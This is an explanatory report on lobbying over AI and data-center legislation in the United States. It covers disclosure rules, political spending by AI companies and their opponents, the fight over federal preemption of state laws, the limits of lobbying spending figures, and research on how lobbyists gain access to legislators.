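# Lobbying on AI and Data-Center Legislation and Its Effect on What Becomes Law

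## Who lobbies on AI and data centers, and what they ask for

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a major subject of lobbying in the United States in the mid-2020s, as Congress and state legislatures took up bills on how companies may build and sell AI systems. States and towns also began to argue over how to tax, power and site data centers, which house the computers that run those systems. Technology companies, investors, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups lobby elected officials on these measures. Federal lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Congress had still passed no general AI law by the summer of 2026, so states had written most of the rules, and much of the lobbying was over whether they could continue to.

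### Lobbying and other political spending

Lobbying is paid contact with officials or their staff to influence law or policy, along with the work that supports that contact. Federal disclosure law uses a narrower definition. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone who works for pay, makes more than one contact with a covered official, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, the president and senior appointees. Research and planning count as lobbying activity if their purpose is to support a contact. A company with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 in a quarter, and an outside firm must register once a client pays it more than $3,500.

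These thresholds leave gaps. A chief executive who meets a dozen senators but spends only a few days of the quarter on it is not legally a lobbyist. A company that pays dues to a trade association (a body funded by companies in one industry that lobbies on their behalf) counts as taking part in the association's lobbying, as an "affiliated organization" under the guidance, only if it contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and helps plan or direct that lobbying.

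Campaign contributions are subject to separate laws. Corporations may not give their own funds to federal candidates, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains. A company can instead set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects donations from its executives, shareholders and their families and may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle, according to the CRS report *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025).

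Two court rulings in 2010 opened the way for super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from corporations, provided they do not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can stay anonymous by giving to a dark money group, which spends on politics without disclosing its donors. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the public filing shows the group's name and not the original source. Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion in 2024 Federal Races*, found that dark money groups passed $1.3 billion of that total to super PACs.

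None of these rules fully covers advertising aimed at the public. An ad urging viewers to call their senator about an AI bill involves no contact between a lobbyist and an official, and such "grassroots" campaigns do not by themselves trigger federal registration (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Massoglia points out that ads that mention a candidate without asking for a vote are also mostly exempt from election reporting, unless they run on television or radio shortly before an election. Some states are stricter. According to the law firm Wiley's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*, New York may require registration from a group that spends more than $5,000 on rallies or letter-writing campaigns about legislation, and California has a reporting rule with the same threshold.

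### Where a bill can stop or change

A new bill in Congress is normally referred to the committee with authority over its subject. Many bills die there without a vote. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair chooses which ones get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). If the chair schedules a working session, members vote on amendments, which can replace the bill's entire text. Both chambers must then pass identical wording, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of 100 votes in practice. The president can veto the result, and Congress rarely gets the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto, so a president's objections tend to shape a bill well before it arrives for signature. State governors also have vetoes and similar leverage.

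This means a lobbyist may need to persuade very few people. A committee chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by taking no action on it.

Sponsors of a proposal that could not pass by itself can attach it to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization, so that colleagues who object have to accept it or vote against the whole package. Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025) reports that in December 2025 lobbyists from many industries were trying to add provisions to that year's defense bill, with AI policy at the center of the fight. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025".

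Many of those lobbyists wanted preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or forbids the laws of a lower one. The broadest form is the state-law moratorium, a proposed federal ban that would stop states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. Congress could also write national rules and displace only the state laws that cover the same ground, or it could set a floor, a minimum that states remain free to exceed. People who say they support "a national standard" may mean any of these, though they differ greatly in practice.

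### The companies and their allies

The most visible split among AI companies is between Anthropic and the people who finance and lead OpenAI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two sides paid for opposing campaigns in the 2026 congressional elections, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). Leading the Future, a super PAC network, got most of its money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, and it wants rules set nationally. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that fights federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate safeguards to replace them.

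Public First Action does not disclose its donors, which makes it a dark money group even though Anthropic announced its own gift. The opposing camp also keeps donors secret, through Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI.

Leading the Future and Public First Action are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both accept some safeguards and want protections for children online. Leading the Future eventually supported New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Its support came after Governor Kathy Hochul had obtained weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, and it still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had pushed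 for the tougher version. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". The two groups therefore disagree about what Congress must enact before it displaces state laws, and how demanding that federal law must be.

Other large companies' interests depend on what they sell. Michigan Public reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has funded super PACs concerned with AI policy in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both back another that works on California legislative races. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each asked the White House for a federal approach that would override state rules. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI systems, has argued against tight limits on selling them to China, while Anthropic wants tighter limits. Microsoft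 and Amazon rent out computing power on a large scale and, like Google and Meta, build data centers, so electricity prices, building permits and taxes matter to them at least as much as rules for AI models do.

These companies lobby together through trade associations. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposes many state technology bills and sues to overturn some that pass. The Data Center Coalition, which represents data center owners and operators, opposes electricity rates that single out its members. It also seeks exemptions from state sales tax on the servers, equipment or electricity that data centers buy.

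Electric utilities earn a regulated return on the plants and lines they build, so they benefit from a surge in demand. But some have asked regulators to require data centers to sign long contracts with minimum payments, in case the demand never arrives. Data center companies have opposed several of those requests. Building trades unions want the construction jobs and often speak in favor of projects at public hearings, while other unions have sought state limits on how employers use AI.

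### The groups on the other side

The industry's opponents have less in common with one another. Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation want testing, disclosure and incident reporting for the most capable models. Its president, Carson, also heads Public First Action, so the safety groups are not fully separate from the money from an AI company. Consumer and digital-rights advocates focus on privacy, discrimination and children. State attorneys general of both parties wrote to Congress in 2025 to oppose a ban on state AI laws, which their own offices enforce. Residents' groups near proposed data centers mostly care about noise, water, farmland and electricity bills. They ask local boards to refuse permits or adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building data centers. Many of these groups have little money, and some have no paid lobbyist.

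Public officials also lobby on AI legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures "strongly opposes" any federal override of state AI laws, by legislation or by executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). Its members have a stake in the issue because preemption would limit their own power to regulate AI.

### The argument over conflicting state rules

The industry's central complaint is that each state will write its own rules. Developers offer the same AI model everywhere, so a company facing different definitions, deadlines and reporting forms in each state must either pay for many compliance programs or follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. In the second case, the legislature of one large state sets policy for people who did not elect it. President Trump adopted this argument in November 2025, when he demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of a "patchwork" of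 state regimes, and followed with an executive order a month later (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

The number of bills lends the complaint some support. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a count of about 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. Most bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of the legislation companies have to monitor than of the rules they have to follow. According to S&P Global, the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, through cheaper procurement and tax revenue from an AI-driven productivity boom. That estimate depends on how much of the boom state laws would otherwise prevent, which is the point in dispute.

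A company can't obey two laws that contradict each other, but it can obey two that require similar reports, though it may have to duplicate some work. The changes to the RAISE Act brought New York closer to California's law, which shows that states can narrow their differences without Congress. The two states did so by settling on the less demanding text, which is why safety groups are only partly reassured.

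A second argument is that if American companies slow down to satisfy regulators, Chinese companies may overtake them, with military and economic consequences that no state legislature is in a position to weigh. This is a serious objection to measures that would delay or prohibit the training of new models, but a much weaker one to requiring companies to publish a safety plan. Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, warning that authoritarian governments may write the rules for AI if the United States doesn't.

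Industry advocates also argue that legislators don't know enough to regulate well. Dickinson, a law professor who favors leaving most of the work to courts and existing law, writes that governments struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, and that even expert staff can't see how companies deploy their systems or how users behave. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, but thinks the most advanced developers need oversight. He proposes that private bodies, supervised by government, certify these developers, who would get protection from some lawsuits in return. Lack of expertise is a real problem, but it also means officials have to learn from others, and the companies are usually the best informed.

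The critics' best argument is that Congress has a long record of failing to regulate technology, and a ban on state laws with no federal law behind it would leave many uses of AI with no specific rules. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive research organization, argues that this could entrench industry power, and it asks Congress to set strong minimum standards that states can exceed. S&P Global reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, accepts the case for a single standard but insists that only Congress can enact one. On this view, people who complain about a patchwork of state laws would be more persuasive if they put equal effort into a substantive national law, which some of them say they want. Yet House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", while Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat,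 described bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing".

### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company will hire lobbyists to win a rule worth hundreds of millions of dollars to it, while citizens have little reason to fight a rule that may cost each of them a few cents.

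Opponents of AI safety laws suspect that dominant companies support them to gain an advantage over smaller rivals. In Dickinson's account, a dominant company presents its own internal practices to lawmakers as the responsible standard, knowing that smaller rivals with fewer resources or different technical designs will struggle to comply. Anthropic is the most natural target of this suspicion because it supports regulation and already employs people to do much of what such laws require.

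The usual reply is that these laws exempt small companies. Their main duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and the laws define these developers by computing power and often by revenue. Ball reasonably objects that the frontier moves so quickly that a fixed computing threshold will in time cover smaller firms that lack the means to comply. A revenue threshold largely avoids this problem, because a developer's revenue doesn't rise just because models become cheaper to train. Ball would prefer to regulate the company as a whole rather than the individual model.

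The largest AI developers are divided over safety laws, though they should all want them if the laws mainly protected them from competition. Anthropic supports such laws, while OpenAI's president has helped finance a campaign against a leading sponsor of one. Regulatory capture can also happen through laws that remove obligations, which can benefit an industry as much as new rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the tech industry praised the White House's March 2026 framework for urging Congress to preempt state laws on developer liability. The motives of a law's supporters are therefore weak evidence of whether it is a case of capture. Better evidence would be what compliance costs companies of different sizes and whether new competitors keep entering the market, but the state laws are too recent for much of it to exist.

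### Telling influence from a favorable result

Successful lobbying can keep a bill from being considered, so that it expires in committee without a vote, or defeat it outright. It can also get the bill rewritten, with narrower definitions or smaller fines, or delay its passage or the date it takes effect. Rewriting leaves the best evidence because anyone can compare drafts, while a bill that is never scheduled leaves almost none.

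None of these outcomes proves by itself that lobbying had influence. A claim that lobbying changed a bill depends on what would have happened without the lobbying, which nobody observes directly. Lobbyists have reason to take credit for results that were coming anyway, and their opponents have reason to believe them, because having a powerful enemy helps them raise money.

It is hard to tell how much lobbying contributed to Congress's failure to regulate AI. Inaction suits companies that want no federal rules, but almost all legislation was stalled in 2026. Members also have their own views on AI. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* classed nearly 70 percent of Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of Democrats as generally critical. A Republican who votes the way a technology company wanted may have voted that way without any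 lobbying.

Tennessee legislators stripped down a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. A Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance over the possible loss of $900 million in federal broadband money. Companies may have liked both results and may have lobbied the White House to bring them about, but showing that they lobbied would require separate evidence.

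An industry defeat doesn't necessarily show that its opponents' lobbying worked. Democrats uniformly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025, and advocacy groups campaigned hard against it. But IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes its failure to lingering disagreements among Republicans, some of whom cared most about states' rights or distrusted large technology companies.

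Three checks make such claims easier to judge, whichever side makes them.

1. Who asked for the change? The best evidence is a letter, a piece of testimony or a marked-up draft that requests particular wording which later appears in the bill. A general preference for lighter regulation is much weaker, because it would match almost any industry-friendly amendment.
2. When did they ask? The request has to come before the change, and before the decision-maker had settled on it. Leading the Future's support for the final RAISE Act shows that the group could live with the result. Coming afterward, it can't show that the group produced it.
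3. What else could explain it? A governor may have wanted the same amendment for budget reasons, or the votes may never have been there. Where a rival explanation accounts for the outcome equally well, the lobbying may still have mattered, but the outcome is no longer evidence that it did.

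## How much is spent on lobbying and what the figures measure

Spending figures are the most widely quoted evidence about lobbying. They show which organizations were active and when, but not what they asked for. The usual estimate for federal AI lobbying in 2025 is almost $130 million, but the method behind it overstates some spending and leaves out other spending.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* searched lobbying firms' reports for AI-related keywords, then added up the fees from clients whose reports matched. The firms earned $37.2 million of that total in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. Reports don't divide a fee among subjects, so a client's whole fee counted even if AI was one of ten subjects listed. The keywords were also broad and included "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses".

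But the analysts left out the reports that companies file on their own lobbying operations. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, and that top technology and AI companies together spent more than $100 million for the first time. Those company totals cover every subject, from taxes to children's safety. They also include fees paid to outside firms, so adding them to the $130 million would count some money twice. The $130 million is best understood as what lobbying firms earned from clients with at least some interest in AI.

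Some of the growth in the AI lobbying total may come from relabeling existing work. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "Every client has AI embedded now." If a hospital chain that has paid the same firm for years to lobby on Medicare adds AI to its list of subjects in 2025, its whole fee counts toward the AI total, even though the chain is spending no more than before.

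### Company totals through the third quarter of 2026

Company totals avoid the relabeling problem because they cover lobbying on all subjects. The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars, rounded, from Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

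| Company | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the growth. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia's $1.25 million, and its spending in the first half of the year exceeded the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta still spent almost twice as much in the second quarter as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Meta's spending was unusually high in early 2025, when it faced a federal antitrust case, so changes in its total may have little to do with AI.

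In October 2026, companies filed their lobbying reports for July to September. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, again the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the previous quarter, according to the Project On Government Oversight's analysis, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

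Part of this increase is probably a reaction to government activity. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a study of 836 companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2008 and 2025, found that lobbying spending tends to rise when policymaking is most active. It also found that 78 percent of the companies had filed at least one federal lobbying report, so lobbying by an AI company is not unusual.

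Counts of lobbyists have similar problems. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) by Issue One, a political reform group. The number rose to 324 in the second quarter, and Alphabet's count rose from 88 to 111, according to the group's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

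These are counts of people, many of whom work only part of the time for the company in question. In the first quarter, 30 of the 307 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. A lobbyist with a dozen clients counts the same as a full-time employee. The count also doesn't show how many of the 307 worked on AI.

### How a disclosure report is made

A company or outside firm must register once someone working for it meets the federal definition of a lobbyist and its lobbying costs or fees pass the quarterly threshold. It then reports every quarter. An outside firm files a separate report for each client, stating the income received from that client. A company with its own lobbyists reports its lobbying expenses, which include staff time, overhead and fees paid to outside firms. Both kinds of report list the lobbyists, the subjects and often the bills they worked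 on, and the chamber or agency they contacted, but do not have to name the individual official.

A federal lobbying report gives one dollar figure for the whole quarter, usually an estimate. The law doesn't require filers to divide it by issue, which would be difficult because a single meeting with a senator's staff may cover export controls, a defense contract and a privacy bill. Federal rules also let companies report the amount they calculate for tax purposes. That amount can include state lobbying and appeals to the public, which the ordinary federal definition of lobbying leaves out, so two companies' totals may measure different things.

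Large companies may also file under several names. Munis (2026) explains in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that Alphabet reports through its subsidiaries and spent $4.13 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios gives $2.9 million for Google in the same quarter. Both figures can be correct, but someone who compares one source's figure for Google with another's figure for Alphabet will mistake the difference for growth in spending.

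### Working through one report

Estimates of AI lobbying spending depend on how they count firms that also lobby on other subjects. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, spent $1.3 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). That lobbying covered digital assets, AI, tax, financial technology, open-source AI and the annual defense bill.

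The report does not show how much of the $1.3 million went to AI lobbying. Counting the full amount because AI appears in the report would include whatever the firm spent on cryptocurrency and tax. Dividing the money equally among the six subjects and counting the two on AI would give about $430,000, but nothing in the report supports an equal division. The defense bill could be counted as an AI subject or not, because in late 2025 it might have been used to override state AI laws.

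Bloomberg Government counts what outside firms earned from the company on contracts that mention AI, which came to $1 million for all of 2025. It excludes the company's own report, which was larger than that for a single quarter. As an estimate of the company's AI lobbying, the figure could be too high, because some contracts also covered other subjects, or too low, because it omits the work of the company's own staff.

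Adding the two kinds of report together counts payments to outside lobbyists twice. Andreessen Horowitz paid its outside lobbyists $1 million a year, an average of $250,000 a quarter. If it paid that amount in the third quarter, the $250,000 would appear both in its own $1.3 million of expenses and in the outside firms' income. The sum would be $1.55 million, though the company spent only $1.3 million.

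Published totals may count fees paid to outside lobbying firms twice. The second-quarter figures in The Next Web for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to $4.42 million. POGO reported a 23 percent increase to $7.5 million, which implies about $6.1 million for the same companies and quarter. Double-counting could explain the gap, though POGO may have had another reason for its higher figure. The growth rate is still informative if POGO counted both quarters the same way.

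Even a company that sells only AI spends part of its lobbying budget on issues other than AI legislation. Anthropic's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 listed defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", which are central to its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, as Axios reported. It also listed export controls, energy infrastructure and permitting. The $1.6 million is a fair measure of Anthropic's federal lobbying but would greatly overstate its spending on, for example, a bill requiring safety reports.

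For the same reason, claims about spending on a single issue need evidence beyond the lobbying reports. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) links the $10 million to Nvidia's effort to sell chips to China. Export controls were clearly a priority for Nvidia, but in late 2025 it also reported lobbying on energy, quantum computing, workforce development and research.

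### What the federal reports leave out

Strategic advice is the clearest omission from the lobbying figures. TurbineOne, a defense AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its messaging on AI. Forbes Tate was among the 20 firms with the most AI lobbying revenue in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, but it is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees stay private. This is not necessarily improper, because a consultant can explain which committee matters, draft the client's argument and prepare its chief executive for a meeting without ever contacting an official, and consultants who make no such contacts do not have to register.

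Lobbying figures also omit much advertising, as well as grants to universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, unless the grants pay for reportable lobbying. A company can fund research that legislators later hear about from an apparently independent expert without disclosing the grant in its lobbying report. Political donations are reported elsewhere, if at all. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

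The federal figures are especially incomplete for data centers because they leave out lobbying of state and local governments, which decide most questions about data centers' taxes and permits. The Data Center Coalition, the owners' trade association, spent $123,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. By early 2026 it was spending $420,000 a quarter, which is still small compared with Meta's spending.

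State records fill part of the gap. New York and California both require organizations that lobby to report their spending and identify the bills they worked on. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) describes Alphabet and Meta concentrating their New York spending on bills such as the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for large AI developers. But neither state requires a company to divide its spending among bills, so the records can show that a company lobbied on the RAISE Act and how much it spent in the state overall, but not how much it spent on that act. Adding up the totals of every company that listed an AI bill would therefore include spending on other bills, which is the same problem the federal estimate has.

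### The totals in scale

Large technology companies lobby on about the same scale as defense contractors, which depend on federal decisions and have lobbied heavily for decades. In the second quarter of 2026, seven of the largest technology companies, including Nvidia and Tesla, spent $21.25 million, while the eight largest defense contractors spent $19.68 million, according to The Next Web. Lockheed Martin, the biggest defense spender, reported $4.18 million, less than Meta or Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $3.17 million, about $1 million less than Lockheed.

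These sums are tiny next to what the companies invest. Meta's capital spending, largely on data centers and the equipment in them, was about $72 billion in 2025. It spent less than 40 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of capital spending. A company investing this much could afford a far larger lobbying budget, so money probably doesn't limit its lobbying. The budget is also a poor guide to how much a company cares about a bill, since even a large campaign costs it very little.

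The same amounts matter much more to smaller organizations, and residents' groups and small nonprofits may be unable to afford even one full-time lobbyist. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, has a point about these groups, but he overstated it when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic outspends OpenAI on lobbying and supports some safety laws, and the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

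### Disclosure reforms

The easiest improvement would be to make companies report payments to outside firms on a separate line, with each firm's name. Anyone could then combine the two kinds of report without counting the same fees twice. A common identification number for a parent company and its subsidiaries would clear up the confusion between Google and Alphabet. Neither change would require companies to collect much new information.

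Breaking down lobbying spending by issue would be more useful but harder to do well. Companies could estimate the share of their lobbying that went to each major bill, using broad ranges such as under 10 percent, 10 to 50 percent, and more than 50 percent. They would have some freedom to choose a flattering answer, and meetings about several bills would be hard to classify. But even rough estimates would show whether AI legislation was the main purpose of a $1.3 million budget or a minor part of it.

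Reports could also give the date of each significant contact and the office involved, which would be more useful for judging influence than better spending figures. A record that a company met a committee chair two days before an amendment appeared, for example, would help establish when the company made its request, though not what it said. Canada already requires lobbyists to disclose many of their arranged conversations with senior officials, including the officials' names.

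Extending disclosure to strategic advice, advertising and research grants would close the largest gaps, but it raises stronger objections. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and groups with unpopular views may have good reason to keep their supporters private. Small organizations would also find the paperwork harder than Meta would. A high spending threshold of, say, $100,000 a quarter would remove much of the paperwork problem, because it would cover national campaigns and exempt most residents' groups. It would do less to address the concerns about petition rights and privacy, because a large advocacy group can have vulnerable donors too. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules for election spending, which involve the same conflict between public information and donor privacy.

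## How lobbyists reach legislators and their staff

A member of the House of Representatives may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, who have to cover every subject Congress deals with and answer mail from the district. The aide who handles AI usually handles several other subjects too. Lobbyists can do some of that aide's work, which helps explain why they spend so much time with staff. Researchers disagree about what legislators get from the relationship, and their explanations imply different predictions about whom companies will contact.

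### Three accounts of why access matters

In the exchange account of lobbying, lobbyists and legislators trade favors, typically campaign money for votes. If so, an interest group should concentrate on legislators whose votes it needs but doesn't already have, and an organization with nothing to trade should struggle to get a meeting. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that this account fits the evidence badly. Political action committees give mostly to legislators who already agree with them, and research institutes that make no campaign donations get plenty of meetings. The implied prices are also implausibly low. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. In addition, neither side could enforce the deal in court.

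The studies that Hall and Deardorff review generally find that lobbyists contact their allies most, avoid their enemies and approach undecided legislators infrequently. These findings conflict with the information account of lobbying, in which lobbyists change legislators' minds by telling them things they don't know, such as how a bill would affect employers in the district. Legislators have to allow for lobbyists' interest in shading the truth. If this account were right, lobbyists should spend most of their time on undecided legislators and some on wavering allies whom the other side is also courting, and they should have little reason to visit their firmest allies.

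Hall and Deardorff explain lobbying as a legislative subsidy. Lobbyists supply research, drafting, political intelligence and labor to legislators who already share their goals, so that those legislators can do more to advance them. In the model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between one issue and everything else, and the lobbyist's help lets the legislator accomplish more with that effort without changing the legislator's preferences.

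If a lobbyist saves an office ten hours by writing a speech that the member already planned to give, an office that spends 10 percent of its time on AI will put one of those hours into AI, assuming its priorities stay the same. An office that spends half its time on AI will put in five hours. The lobbyist therefore gains most by helping the allies who already spend the most time on AI.

Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in that the more a legislator's staff work on an issue they share with a lobbyist, the more help the lobbyist gives them. Because a lobbyist can't introduce an amendment, the staff must set other work aside to use that help. This draws their effort toward the shared issue and often away from others.

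This theory predicts that lobbyists will favor strong allies, especially committee leaders and others whose effort accomplishes the most. It also explains why groups with no campaign money get access. Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that lobbyists try to change minds when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming, and the result is in doubt. They don't think all three conditions hold very often.

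Under this theory, lobbying can skew what Congress works on without any corruption. Legislators accept help with causes they already support, but if most of that help comes from groups that can afford professional lobbyists, Congress will put more work into those groups' causes than into other people's.

Contact patterns alone can't show which account is right. *Testing theories of lobbying* (Foster, 2021) warns that it is risky to draw conclusions from whether companies lobby apparent allies or opponents. A Democrat who wants both mandatory safety audits and a single national standard could be an AI company's opponent on one clause and its ally on another. The accounts also overlap. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews some models in which groups give money to compete for a policymaker's limited time, then use that time to supply information.

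### Meetings

In a typical meeting, a lobbyist explains how a bill would affect the client and reports where other offices stand, and may bring someone from the member's district. The aide gets a quick briefing and some warning of who will object. The office doesn't have to act afterward, and a company that meets only junior aides may never reach the person who decides.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get better meetings. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted House members to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. The group emailed the schedulers of 191 members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill, requesting a meeting with about a dozen of the group's supporters. All the supporters had given to political campaigns, but only the emails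 to 64 randomly chosen offices described them as "local campaign donors". The emails to the other 127 offices described them as "local constituents". The requests were otherwise identical.

| Most senior person the supporters met | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
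| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label had little effect on whether an office agreed to meet but a large effect on whom it sent. If the label had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one for chiefs of staff and above would appear less than 1% of the time. The evidence about members is weaker (p = 0.07) because it is based on five meetings in one group and three in the other.

The email didn't say that the supporters had given to the member they wanted to see, so offices weren't simply repaying a donation. They may have assumed that donors knew more about the issue, or hoped for a future donation, which would fit the exchange account. Hall and Deardorff suggest that a contribution can also signal that a group and a legislator want the same thing. The same proportion of members in each group cosponsored the bill during the study, but there were only nine cosponsors in total,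 too few to show whether better access changed anything.

Kalla and Broockman see little reason to think offices would respond less to corporate executives who donate, but they didn't test this. The head of a large AI company can probably get a meeting without mentioning donations, so the experiment is better evidence about the gap between ordinary donors and other voters.

### Drafting and marking up bills

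Lobbyists also offer legislators finished bill text. This is valuable on a technical subject, because the definition of a "frontier developer" determines which companies a bill covers, and few aides could write that definition without help. Congress employs lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal language, but they don't decide what the policy should be. An aide who gets a workable definition from a company saves days of research but may not notice which companies it leaves out.

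The New York Times reported in 2013 that more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill loosening rules on derivatives trading reflected Citigroup's recommendations. The bill passed the House and stalled in the Senate, but Congress attached a version of it to a must-pass spending bill in December 2014. Lobbyists also write statements for lawmakers. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) cites a report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech ghostwrote all or part of the statements that more than a dozen lawmakers made on health care in 2009.

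Text that a lobbyist supplies is easier to trace than a conversation, so it can embarrass a bill's sponsor if the draft leaks. Other members can also rewrite it. Even if the bill matches the lobbyist's draft word for word, the legislator might have sought the same result in different words, as the subsidy theory would predict.

### Testimony

Committees choose their witnesses, so a company can't insist on testifying. An executive who is invited can define the problem for senators and reporters and put favored solutions on the public record. Senators get expert answers and press attention, and they can ask hostile questions. Even a memorable hearing may not lead to legislation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to support a federal agency that would license the most powerful models, but Congress never created one.

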